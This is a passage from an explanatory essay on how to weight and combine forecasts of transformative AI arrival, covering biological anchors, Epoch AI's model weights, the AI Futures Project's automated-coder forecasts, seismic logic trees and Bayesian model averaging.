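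To prove this, let C be the computation that TAI requires and A(y) the computation a developer can afford by year y, which never falls. TAI arrives by year y exactly when C ≤ A(y). Let F_k now be the cumulative distribution of C under anchor k. Independence means that learning A(y) would reveal nothing about C or about which anchor is right. If A(y) takes the value a, the chance of arrival under anchor k is therefore F_k(a), and averaging over the possible values of A(y) gives

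P(T ≤ y | k) = E[F_k(A(y))].

Mixing the dates means taking the weighted average of these probabilities, Σ w_k E[F_k(A(y))]. Mixing the requirements first gives one distribution, F = Σ w_k F_k, and the probability of arrival is then

E[F(A(y))] = E[Σ w_k F_k(A(y))] = Σ w_k E[F_k(A(y))].

The last step holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The same argument works for every year, so the two distributions over dates are identical.

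A forecaster can therefore compute each anchor's dates once and then try any set of weights without running the model again. Averaging quantiles doesn't generally allow this, because the average of two requirements converts to the average of their two dates only if the logarithm of affordable compute grows linearly over time, and Cotra's ceilings make its growth nonlinear.

Her model meets the conditions for prices and spending, where the same fixed forecast applies to every anchor, but not quite for algorithms, where the limits on progress differ between anchors. This can be fixed by first reducing each anchor's requirement by its own algorithmic progress, then mixing the requirements separately for each year.

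Dependence between the compute requirement and the growth of affordable compute causes more trouble. Suppose TAI is equally likely to require 10³⁰ or 10³⁵ operations, and affordable compute is equally likely to grow fast or slowly. The lower requirement becomes affordable in 2032 if growth is fast and in 2038 if it is slow. The higher requirement becomes affordable in 2045 if growth is fast and in 2060 if it is slow. The table varies only the dependence between requirement and growth.

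| Chance of fast growth if the requirement is low, and if it is high | TAI by 2035 | TAI by 2040 | TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (independent) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% and 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% and 80% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In every row, each requirement and fast growth have a probability of one half. A forecaster who mixes the requirements and then draws the growth rate separately will always get the first row, however the two are actually linked. Mixing dates gives the right answer as long as the forecaster calculates each anchor's dates using the growth expected if that anchor is correct.

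The second row seems the most realistic. Karnofsky suggests that AI that is not yet transformative could bring a transformative training run forward by earning money or by helping researchers make computation cheaper. If the requirement is low, useful products should come sooner and investment should grow faster. Both very early and very late dates then become more likely than Cotra's fixed forecast implies.

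### Bounds, a forecast, or no evidence at all

People who have used or attacked the report disagree about what its distribution is for. Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, does not treat it as a direct forecast. The model assumes that developers will train one enormous system by brute-force trial and error, with computation as the only serious obstacle. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says that TAI will almost certainly not come about this way. Suitable training data might be very hard to find, which would delay TAI, or an algorithmic breakthrough might make the huge training runs unnecessary.

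He uses the anchors to decide which dates would be surprising. According to the model, developers in 2060 will be able to afford about the largest training runs that anyone could imagine needing, for models ten times the size of the brain. By 2100 they will be able to run as much computation as all animals in history combined. He would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060 and significantly surprised if it had not by 2100. His probabilities are at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He would find it hard to sympathise with estimates outside 10–50% for 2036, 25–75% for 2060 and 33–90% for 2100.

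These numbers rely partly on judgement from outside the model. Karnofsky says that mild surprise would normally mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks claims about TAI carry a burden of proof. His late bounds depend less on the exact weights than the median does, since even the long-horizon anchor's median is roughly affordable by 2060 in the model. But they also depend on researchers overcoming the other obstacles in time, which makes them uncertain.

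Karnofsky believes Cotra mostly agrees with him. Her own account suggests she also took the output at face value as a forecast. She writes that the model's results were close to her overall probabilities in 2020, because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from them.

Karnofsky contrasts the anchors with climate models, which try to include every major factor. A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report, instead thinks the framework is to AI forecasting what climate models are to climate forecasting. The reviewer thinks people should put their own assumptions into it rather than average its dates with those of other models. Someone who thinks data is the main obstacle could enter a much higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement. The framework can accommodate such views, but the more of them a forecaster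 enters, the less the biology contributes to the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, rejects the biological comparison itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews his dispute with Cotra. He mainly argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He compares the method to predicting AI from the brain's power consumption. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. If he is right, changing the weights can't help, because all the estimates being averaged are irrelevant.

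Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism depends on assumptions about how TAI will be developed that the report does not make. Cotra's report, written before Yudkowsky's essay, also contains a partial answer. She used the brain's computation as a starting point and adjusted it with evidence from machine learning. The framework also implies that AI models in 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which Cotra thought was not obviously inconsistent with what she saw. This is a weak test, since nobody has a good way to compare a language model with a bee, but an anchor based on the brain's power consumption of 20 watts would fail even this test.

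Neither side has clearly been proved right since. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the importance of scale and the AI boom, and finds that its assumptions held up in most cases where people challenged them at the time. But it no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and it says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Karnofsky's lower bound of 10% by 2036 fits that range well, but his upper bound of 50% by the same year now looks much harder to defend.

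## Where do judged weights come from, and what do they mean?

Cotra set the weights on her six anchors herself. Other forecasters have asked several people to weight whole models that have little in common, and the results show that people can mean many different things by a weight.

### Epoch AI's eight respondents

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the published forecasts of transformative AI and asked eight of its staff to weight them. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models. Besides Cotra's biological anchors, these were:

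- Semi-informative priors: Tom Davidson's model treats AI research as a long run of failed attempts and asks how likely the next ones are to succeed.
- Phase transitions: this model asks how often the world economy has switched to a much more productive way of working.
- Insights: this model puts a distribution on the share of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, and assumes the rest will come at a steady pace.
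- Whole brain emulation: this model estimates when it will be possible to scan a human brain and run it on a computer.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
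| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Epoch's combination | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | | |

The respondents disagreed mainly about how much to trust models built on details, such as the price of computation, over models built on base rates. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another 0.14, though four of the eight chose weights between 0.40 and 0.49, close to the average of 0.50. They agreed more about whole brain emulation. They gave it little weight because current AI progress has little to do with emulating brains and because its projections of computing power had not come true.

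The combined median is 37 years later than that of biological anchors, the model with half the weight. Almost all of the other half went to models that give a probability of about 20% or less for the whole century, so the combination only reaches 50% late in Cotra's biological anchors curve, where probability rises slowly. The combination reaches 90% in 3022.

Applying the average weights to the five rows gives 6%, 29% and 51%, rather than Epoch's 8%, 27% and 54%, probably because Epoch fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the few known points of each model and averaged the curves. With 51% by 2100, the median would fall in the 2090s, so the curve fitting seems to have moved it by several years. Epoch's average weights also differ from the plain averages of the eight published sets, which are 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions. Epoch may have averaged the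 raw answers before rescaling them, which would give more influence to respondents who used larger numbers.

### Averaging models and averaging people

Epoch's staff also weighted five forecasts based on judgement. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, received 0.40 and the forecasting platform Metaculus 0.23. Cotra's personal forecast received 0.17, Karnofsky's 0.12, and a survey of machine-learning researchers 0.08. The combined median was 2045.

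Epoch used a different formula for each group. For the models it used the mixture, on the grounds that each model starts from its own assumptions:

P(TAI by year y) = Σ P(assumptions of model k) × P(TAI by year y | assumptions of model k).

For the judgements it used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the combined odds are

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × o_n^w_n,

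which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Epoch's reason was that a person's forecast already takes everything into account, including the models, so it isn't conditional on one set of assumptions. For forecasts of that kind Epoch followed what it regards as best practice among forecasters.

A better reason is that the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 80%, which are odds of 1/4 and 4. The geometric mean is 1, or 50%. If both then learn something that multiplies the odds of the event by four, the combined odds become 4, or 80%. If each person updates first, their odds become 1 and 16, and the geometric mean is again 4. This works because the weights sum to one, so multiplying each person's odds by four multiplies the combined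 odds by four. A linear average with fixed weights lacks this property. Updating after averaging gives 80%, while updating first gives 50% and 94%, which average to 72%.

This failing of the linear average is tolerable, even desirable, when the forecasts come from models. New evidence should change how much a forecaster trusts each model, so there is no reason to hold the weights fixed.

One confident model can also dominate the geometric mean. Models A and B put the probability of arrival by 2030 at 31% and 0.1%. With equal weights, the mixture gives 15% and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.4%. If A's assumptions have an even chance of being true, 2.4% is far too low, because half of A's 31% is already about 15%.

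The choice of formula matters less with Epoch's numbers. For the judgements, both formulas give 57% by 2050 because the five forecasts are close together. For the models, the probabilities in the table give 24% by 2050 with the geometric mean and 29% with the mixture.

### Three ways to forecast an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has applied judged weights to parts of a single model, its AI Futures model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define it as an AI so valuable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) such a system requires. Until August 2026, the model based this estimate on time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI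 systems can complete. Using that method, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The August version added two methods. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other combines a fitted curve relating a leading developer's revenue to its models' capability with a guess at how much revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone.

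A simple form of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's central guesses for them are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the automated coder in May 2028.

METR had recommended using uplift instead of time horizons, expecting even rough estimates of uplift to give much tighter intervals. This seems right, but present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, while responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With his other two inputs unchanged, the automated coder is forecast for spring 2030 if uplift is 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it is 4. That range of about two and a half years is wide for one input, but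 much narrower than the 21 years METR found for a single time-horizon parameter.

Each author chose a set of weights for the three methods. The AI Futures Project runs the model separately with each method and mixes the resulting distributions. All three authors gave uplift the most weight, because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder implies than what time horizon or revenue, and because the trend in uplift looks closer to exponential than the trend in time horizons. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure. Kokotajlo's weight on uplift was 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted his forecast page in the comments on the project's post. The same reader gives the uplift method's dates as November 2026 (10%), October 2027 (median) and May 2031 (90%). This median is earlier than the simple version's because, in the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over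 more of the work. Other readers trusted the revenue method least, since a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that works without human coders.

The weights turned out to matter little, because the three methods gave similar dates. The authors' final forecasts, which include adjustments by hand, differ much more:

| Author | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
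| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for what the model leaves out. Halstead thought the model's probabilities for the arrival of the automated coder were too high, and lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. This is about the same as giving 11–14% of the weight to an unlisted model in which the automated coder arrives after 2035.

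Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. A mixture can't justify this, since mixing three identical distributions returns the same distribution. Agreement justifies a narrower forecast only if the methods are separate measurements of one quantity, each with its own errors. Here they share the rest of the model, and the same person chose their inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

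Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, but if its estimate is roughly right, the agreement in August was poor evidence that the model was sound.

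### What the number stands for

The weights in Epoch's review come from asking staff how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methodology were to be "essentially accurate". The review also describes the answers as rough measures of the models' "relative trustworthiness", which readers shouldn't take as exact probabilities. Only the first interpretation, as probabilities of being accurate, justifies the mixture formula, and it requires exactly one of the models to be right. That condition fails if none of them is right or if more than one is.

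All the models may be wrong. Suppose one respondent thinks biological anchors have a 50% chance of being accurate, semi-informative priors 28%, and so on up to a total of 100%. Another thinks each model is only a fifth as likely to be accurate, for a total of 20%. Once Epoch rescales the answers to sum to one, the two sets of weights are identical. Yet the second respondent is 80% sure that every model is wrong, and the formula leaves out what would happen then. With Epoch's combined figure of 27% by 2050, this respondent's probability should be

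0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × q,

where q is the probability of TAI by 2050 if all five models are wrong. That can be anything from 5% to 85%. Cotra avoided the problem by reserving 10% for the failure of all her anchors and saying what she expected in that case.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. He argues that forecasts built on METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete, and cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. A forecaster who finds this persuasive could move weight from models based on time horizons to models based on uplift, which at least concerns real work. If every listed model relied on time horizons, no reweighting would correct the overstatement.

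Averaging can also fail because two models may both be right given the information they use. Davidson's model deliberately uses little: when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it, and that it has not yet succeeded. Its 20% by 2100 could be right given only those facts, and Cotra's 78% could be right for someone who also knows the price of computation. In that case the forecaster should use Cotra's figure, which takes more into account, rather than average the two, because Davidson's figure is a starting point for Cotra's.

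Whole brain emulation causes a different kind of overlap. It is another route to powerful AI, so its forecast and Cotra's could both be correct, and the first route to finish would reach the milestone. The two probabilities by 2050 are 47% and 25%. If the routes were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds by then would be 1 − (0.53 × 0.75) = 60%, but no mixture of the two forecasts can exceed 47%. The routes are probably not independent, because progress in one field could help the other or remove the incentive to pursue it, but a weighted average is still the wrong way to combine forecasts for parallel routes.

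More modestly, a weight can be read as the probability that a model will prove the *best* on the list. Barring ties, one of them will, even if all are false. For a single arrival date, however, a forecaster who sets weights this way comes close to assuming the answer. Model A gets a better log score than Model B if the milestone comes before about 2041, but not if it comes later. Giving A a 70% chance of proving better therefore means giving arrival by about 2041 a 70% chance. The models still determine the shape of the curve on either side of that year.

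If a weight measures relative reliability instead, it makes sense even when every model is false. The reasons AI Futures gives for favouring uplift are of this kind, since they concern how well one can measure each trend and how safely one can extend it. But judging one method more reliable than another doesn't show whether it should have 55% of the weight or 90%. Choosing between those figures requires a record of how often such methods have been right and by how much they have missed, and nobody has one for arrival dates.

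The remaining interpretation is that a weight measures trust, meaning how much of the final forecast a person is willing to let each model determine. This is close to Le and Clarke's suggestion that a weight expresses reliance on a model for prediction. It doesn't assume that any model is true, and it seems to describe the AI examples most accurately. It also gives the weights no justification of their own, so a forecaster should check them by asking whether they would accept the resulting probabilities.

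Suppose someone uses only biological anchors and semi-informative priors, and believes there is a 40% chance of TAI by 2050. The weight w on biological anchors must satisfy 47w + 11(1 − w) = 40, so w is about 0.81. The same weight implies a 67% chance by 2100. If the person also believes the chance by 2100 is about two thirds, the weights express their view well. If they believe it is 85%, no weights can express their view, because neither model gives more than 78%. They then need another model, or should stop claiming that their forecast comes from these two.

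### Logic trees in seismic hazard analysis

Engineers have argued over the same question for decades. To design a nuclear plant or a dam, they need the annual probability that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. The calculation depends on choices that the data don't settle, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce and the formula that predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance.

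A logic tree sets out these choices as a series of forks. At each fork, experts give every branch a weight, and the weights sum to one. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of that combination of choices. If one maximum magnitude has a weight of 0.6 and one shaking formula has a weight of 0.3, the path through both has a weight of 0.18. The analyst calculates the hazard for each path, then reports the weighted average and usually several fractiles, such as the hazard level below which half the weight lies.

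Seismic hazard analysts elicit weights far more formally than Epoch does. In the late 1980s, two large studies of nuclear sites in the eastern United States reached quite different average hazards, partly because they had used their experts differently. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) responded with guidelines in 1997. Experts following them share data and challenge one another's interpretations in workshops, and their weights should represent the range of views in the informed technical community as well as their own preferences. This procedure makes the weights easier to defend but doesn't determine what they mean.

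Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2005) that branch weights express the relative merit of the models and are not probabilities in the usual sense. They therefore preferred to base designs on a chosen fractile of the hazard rather than its mean. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied the same year with *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*.

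Engineers care whether the weights are probabilities because that determines what the mean represents. In an invented example, three branches with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give annual probabilities of damaging shaking of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. The mean is about 1 in 1,400, and 70% of it comes from the branch with a tenth of the weight. The median is 1 in 10,000. The mean can't be read as the probability of damaging shaking if the weights only rate each branch's merit. If the weights are probabilities, it can, and an engineer who uses the median underestimates that probability by a factor of about seven.

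Using fractiles instead doesn't avoid the problem, because calculating a fractile also means adding up weights as if they were probabilities. Fractiles can also be unstable. In Epoch's results for 2050, half the weight is on models that give 25% or less and half is on one that gives 47%. A tiny change in the weights would move the weighted median from one figure to the other, while the mean would barely change from 29%.

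Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn defended reading the weights as probabilities in *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities* (2011). They showed that if experts score each model for quality and then rescale the scores to sum to one, the result becomes less sensitive to the scores as the number of models grows. Suppose an expert scores three models 9, 6 and 3. Raising the last score to 9 increases that model's weight from 17% to 38%. With thirty models, ten at each score, the same change increases it only from 1.7% to 4.8%. An analyst who sees that the hazard hardly responds to the scores may conclude that it is robust, when the scoring method caused the insensitivity. An expert who assigns probabilities directly can still give one model out of thirty a weight of 40%.

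Weights do have to obey the rules of probability if the output is to be a probability, but that doesn't make the branches exclusive or complete. Formulas for earthquake shaking often draw on overlapping data, and none is exactly true, so the two failures in Epoch's formula occur here too. Seismologists have at least one advantage over AI forecasters, which is that they can keep checking their formulas against newly recorded earthquakes.

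### Models that forecast different milestones

The mixture formula assumes that every model forecasts the same event, but Epoch AI warns that its sources don't. The whole brain emulation forecast is for a technology that might bring about transformative AI but isn't necessary for it. Samotsvety's judgement-based forecast is for a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge questions both the system and a highly capable human who can consult experts. A mixture of such forecasts isn't a distribution for any one event, so no outcome could show it to be right or wrong.

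*Quickly, There's No Time* also complains that people mean different things by "timelines" when they compare them, from the arrival of some capability to the point at which humans lose control. thezvi, who wrote it, puts the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues adopted that milestone in November and now expect it in 2027. It is roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was around the end of 2028, so the forecast has become earlier by about a year or more. Comparing the new forecast with his August median for the automated coder, November 2027, could make it look as if little had changed.

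The remedy is to convert every forecast to the same milestone before mixing, by adding a distribution for the delay between milestones. Suppose Model A, centred at 2032, forecasts automated coding, while Model B forecasts TAI. If TAI follows automated coding after an average of five years, with a standard deviation of three years, and the delay is independent of the starting date, then A's forecast for TAI is centred at 2037 with a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 years. The equal mixture's probability of TAI by 2036 falls from 42% to 21%, and its median moves from 2040 to about 2045. Independence is again doubtful, because whatever brings automated coding early may also shorten the delay.

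Forecasts can also rest on different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Metaculus forecasts usually have no such condition. Before mixing the two, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and what would happen in one. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out an automated coder before 2030, Halstead's 60% probability of one by January 2030 falls to 42% (0.7 × 0.6).

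## How does Bayesian model averaging turn data into weights?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) starts with weights set by judgment, treats each weight as the prior probability that its model is true, and revises it according to how well that model predicted the data.

### From prior probabilities to weights

Yao and colleagues give the weight of model k, after data y, as

p(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) p(M_j).

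Here p(M_k) is the prior probability and p(y | M_k) is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gave to the data, averaged over its prior for its parameters θ_k:

p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ_k, M_k) p(θ_k | M_k) dθ_k.

The merged forecast is the mixture of the models' predictive distributions with these weights:

p(ỹ | y) = Σ_k p(M_k | y) p(ỹ | y, M_k).

The data therefore do two jobs. They update the parameters inside each model, and they update the weights between models.

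As an invented example, suppose a company sets itself one research goal a year. It reached the goal in the first, second, fourth and fifth years and missed it in the third. A forecaster has two models of its chances and gives each a prior probability of one half. The fixed model puts the chance at 50% every year. In the flexible model the chance is the same every year but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand. The marginal likelihoods are:

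- Fixed model: (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 0.031.
- Flexible model: a chance of θ gives this record a probability of θ⁴(1 − θ), and the average over all values of θ is 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30, or 0.033.

The equal priors cancel, so the fixed model's weight is (1/32) / (1/32 + 1/30) = 48% and the flexible model's is 52%. For the sixth year, the fixed model still forecasts 50%. The flexible model forecasts (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 71%, using Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The merged forecast is 0.48 × 50% + 0.52 × 71% = 61%.

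The flexible model's 1/30 is also the product of the forecasts it would have made each year from the earlier years alone: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 × 2/3. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of log scores. BMA therefore evaluates a model by its total log score on forecasts made one at a time, starting with a forecast based only on the prior.

### Why a wide prior costs a model weight

The flexible model fits the record much better than the weights suggest. Its best value, θ = 0.8, gives the data a probability of 0.082, which is 2.6 times the fixed model's figure. But the marginal likelihood averages over all the values the model allows, most of which predict this record badly. A model's probabilities for all possible records must sum to one, so a model that allows for many different records has less probability to give each one. BMA therefore penalises flexibility without counting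 parameters.

The size of the penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads. Take two models of some AI trend that agree it now grows by three doublings a year. The steady model keeps that rate. The changing model adds c doublings to the rate every year, and its prior for c is a normal curve centred at zero with standard deviation A. The data put c at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2. Over the next five years the steady model expects 15 doublings and the changing model about 24. With prior probabilities of one half each, the results are:

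| A | Changing model's central estimate of c | Changing model's weight | Doublings expected by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 94% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 64% | 20.8 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 15% | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 2% | 15.2 |

From the second row on, neither model's own forecast changes noticeably, yet the mixture moves most of the way from one to the other.

In the second row, a value of 0.6 makes the data 90 times more probable than a value of zero does. The values that fit the data cover a range about 0.5 wide, and a prior with A = 10 has a density of 0.04 per unit near 0.6, so it puts 0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of its probability on those values. The data are therefore 90 × 2% = 1.8 times more probable under the changing model than under the steady one. With A = 100, the density is ten times lower and the ratio falls to 0.18.

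Yao and colleagues give a similar example, in which a parameter has a prior of scale 10 and its estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. Gelman (2011), in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, states the general rule that this probability is proportional to 1/A when the prior scale A is very large. More exactly, the marginal likelihood and the model's odds relative to the other models fall in that proportion, which is why the weight in the table drops from 64% to 15% rather than to 6%.

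A conventional significance test would reject c = 0, because the estimate is three standard errors away from zero, but BMA with A = 100 gives more weight to the model in which c is zero. Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox. Duke University's lecture slides on Bayesian model averaging (2018) warn that vague priors can lead to paradoxes, and require a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one, for any parameter the models don't share. A completely flat prior over an infinite range is not proper, and Gelman points out that flat priors produce marginal likelihoods of zero.

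The penalty is fair if the prior reflects what the modeller believes. Someone who sets A = 1,000 is claiming that the growth rate could easily change by hundreds of doublings a year, and an estimate of 0.6 should count against that claim. But modellers often choose a wide prior only so that the data will determine the estimate, a choice that does no harm inside a single model. Before trusting BMA weights, a forecaster should take equal care over every model's priors, then recompute the weights with wider and narrower ones. If the merged forecast moves as much as it does in the table, the data have not really determined the weights.

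### Computing the marginal likelihood

Some models have an exact formula for the integral, the standard example being linear regression with suitable priors. For others, one could draw parameter values from the prior and average the probability of the data under each, but this is inefficient when the prior is wide. With A = 100, only about 30 of every 10,000 draws of c would fall within two standard errors of 0.6.

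Laplace's method replaces the curve under the integral with a normal curve around its peak. The calculation for A = 10 above was an instance of it, since it multiplied the best fit by the prior density there and by the width of the range that fits. Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, describe how this method sometimes leads to a cruder approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

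log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | θ̂, M) − (d/2) log n,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting set of parameter values, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Standard errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter divides the marginal likelihood by about √n. BIC ignores everything that stays constant as n grows, including the prior. By convention it is −2 times the right-hand side, so a model's weight is proportional to p(M) × exp(−BIC/2).

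For the company's research goals, BIC approximates the flexible model's marginal likelihood as 0.082/√5 = 0.037, while the exact value is 0.033. The approximation gives the model a weight of 54% instead of the exact 52%, which is a good result for five observations.

Using BIC amounts to choosing a prior, even though its formula doesn't contain one. *贝叶斯模型平均*, Wang's lecture notes on BMA, cites a 1995 result by Kass and Wasserman that BIC gives similar answers to a "unit information" prior, which carries about as much information as one observation. If the estimate of c came from 25 observations, such a prior would have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √25 = 1. By BIC, the data would be 90/√25 = 18 times more probable under the changing model, which would get a weight of 95%, close to the first row of the table. A forecaster whose real prior was much wider would get the wrong weight from BIC.

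There can also be too many models to evaluate them all. A regression with 15 possible predictors has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions, one for each subset. A method called Occam's window drops every model that is far less probable than the best one, for instance more than 20 times less probable. A stricter version also drops any model that contains a simpler, more probable one. Wang reports that in a study of crime in 47 US states, the first rule kept 51 of the 32,768 models and the stricter version kept 14. Another method is a random walk among the models that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

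Long lists also make the prior probabilities harder to set. Giving every subset of 13 predictors the same probability amounts to expecting six or seven of them to matter, so it is not as neutral as it looks. Sroka and colleagues describe an alternative in which an expert supplies imaginary data. The analyst updates equal priors on the imaginary data and uses the result as the prior for the real analysis.

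### What BMA guarantees

BMA is optimal under the assumption that the forecaster's priors describe how the data arise. That is, a model is drawn at random with the forecaster's prior probabilities, its parameters are drawn from that model's prior, and it generates both the data and the next outcome. The BMA forecast is then the correct distribution for the next outcome given the data. Any other forecast q that uses the same data has an expected log score lower by KL(p_BMA, q), which is never negative.

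Relying on one model is such an alternative, so BMA should do at least as well as any model on its own. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* credits this result to Madigan and Raftery (1994). It also cites Min and Zellner's (1993) proof that the mean of the BMA forecast minimises expected squared error, provided the list includes the model that generated the data.

Both results concern averages over the forecaster's own probabilities, so BMA can still do worse in a particular case. If the company's chance really is 50% every year, the fixed model's forecast of 50% is better than the mixture's 61%, and BMA is the better choice only for someone who doesn't know that. The guarantee also requires the priors to be right, both between models and within them, and it doesn't hold when no listed model is true.

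### How much BMA improved forecasts

*Bayesian model averaging: a tutorial* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) tests the method on real data by fitting models to some of the cases and forecasting the rest. One example uses a Mayo Clinic trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The analysis covered 304 patients, 123 of whom had died. The models predicted the risk of death from different subsets of 15 variables, including age, treatment and blood measurements. The most probable model had only 17% of the posterior probability, and a model previously published by other statisticians had 5%.

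The test split the patients at random into two halves with 61 deaths each. Sroka and colleagues give scores for the second half that approximate the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. BMA scored 217.1, a model chosen by stepwise selection (removing variables one at a time) scored 220.7, and the model with the highest posterior probability scored 221.6. BMA's lead of 3.6 over stepwise selection, spread over 61 deaths, means that it typically gave about 6% more probability to the patient who died than stepwise selection did.

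Raftery, Madigan and Volinsky (1996), who first published this example in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance*, thought such gains could be clinically useful. Of the patients BMA classed as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for stepwise selection and 72% for the top model. In a comment printed with the tutorial, Draper calculated standard errors of five or six percentage points for these figures. He expected averaging the results over many random splits to produce a statistically significant difference, but not one that mattered much in practice.

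The tutorial's other example predicted body fat from 13 measurements such as weight and wrist size, which gives 8,192 possible linear regressions. Again no model dominated, and the most probable one had 14% of the posterior probability. According to Wang, the tutorial fitted the models to data from 142 people and then predicted body fat for another 109. BMA's 90% intervals contained the true value for 90.8% of those 109, while intervals from single models chosen by three standard methods contained it for less than 85%.

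Draper found that a single regression using all 13 measurements reached 86.4% coverage, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Part of BMA's gain over the selected models therefore came from not discarding predictors. When he simulated a data set ten times as large with the same averages and correlations, the full regression's coverage rose to 89.2%, close to the intended 90%. BMA seems to help most when data are scarce relative to the number of possible predictors.

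Kaplan and Lee (2018) report similar gains in large-scale education assessments, where BMA predicted outcomes better than any of its component models on both interval coverage and the log score. All these tests compare BMA with single models, so they are stronger evidence for averaging in general than for BMA's particular weights.

### Reweighting rules for the arrival of AGI

The semi-informative priors model that Epoch's staff weighted uses this kind of updating. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He uses only the record of unsuccessful effort through the end of 2020 and rough comparisons to other technologies.

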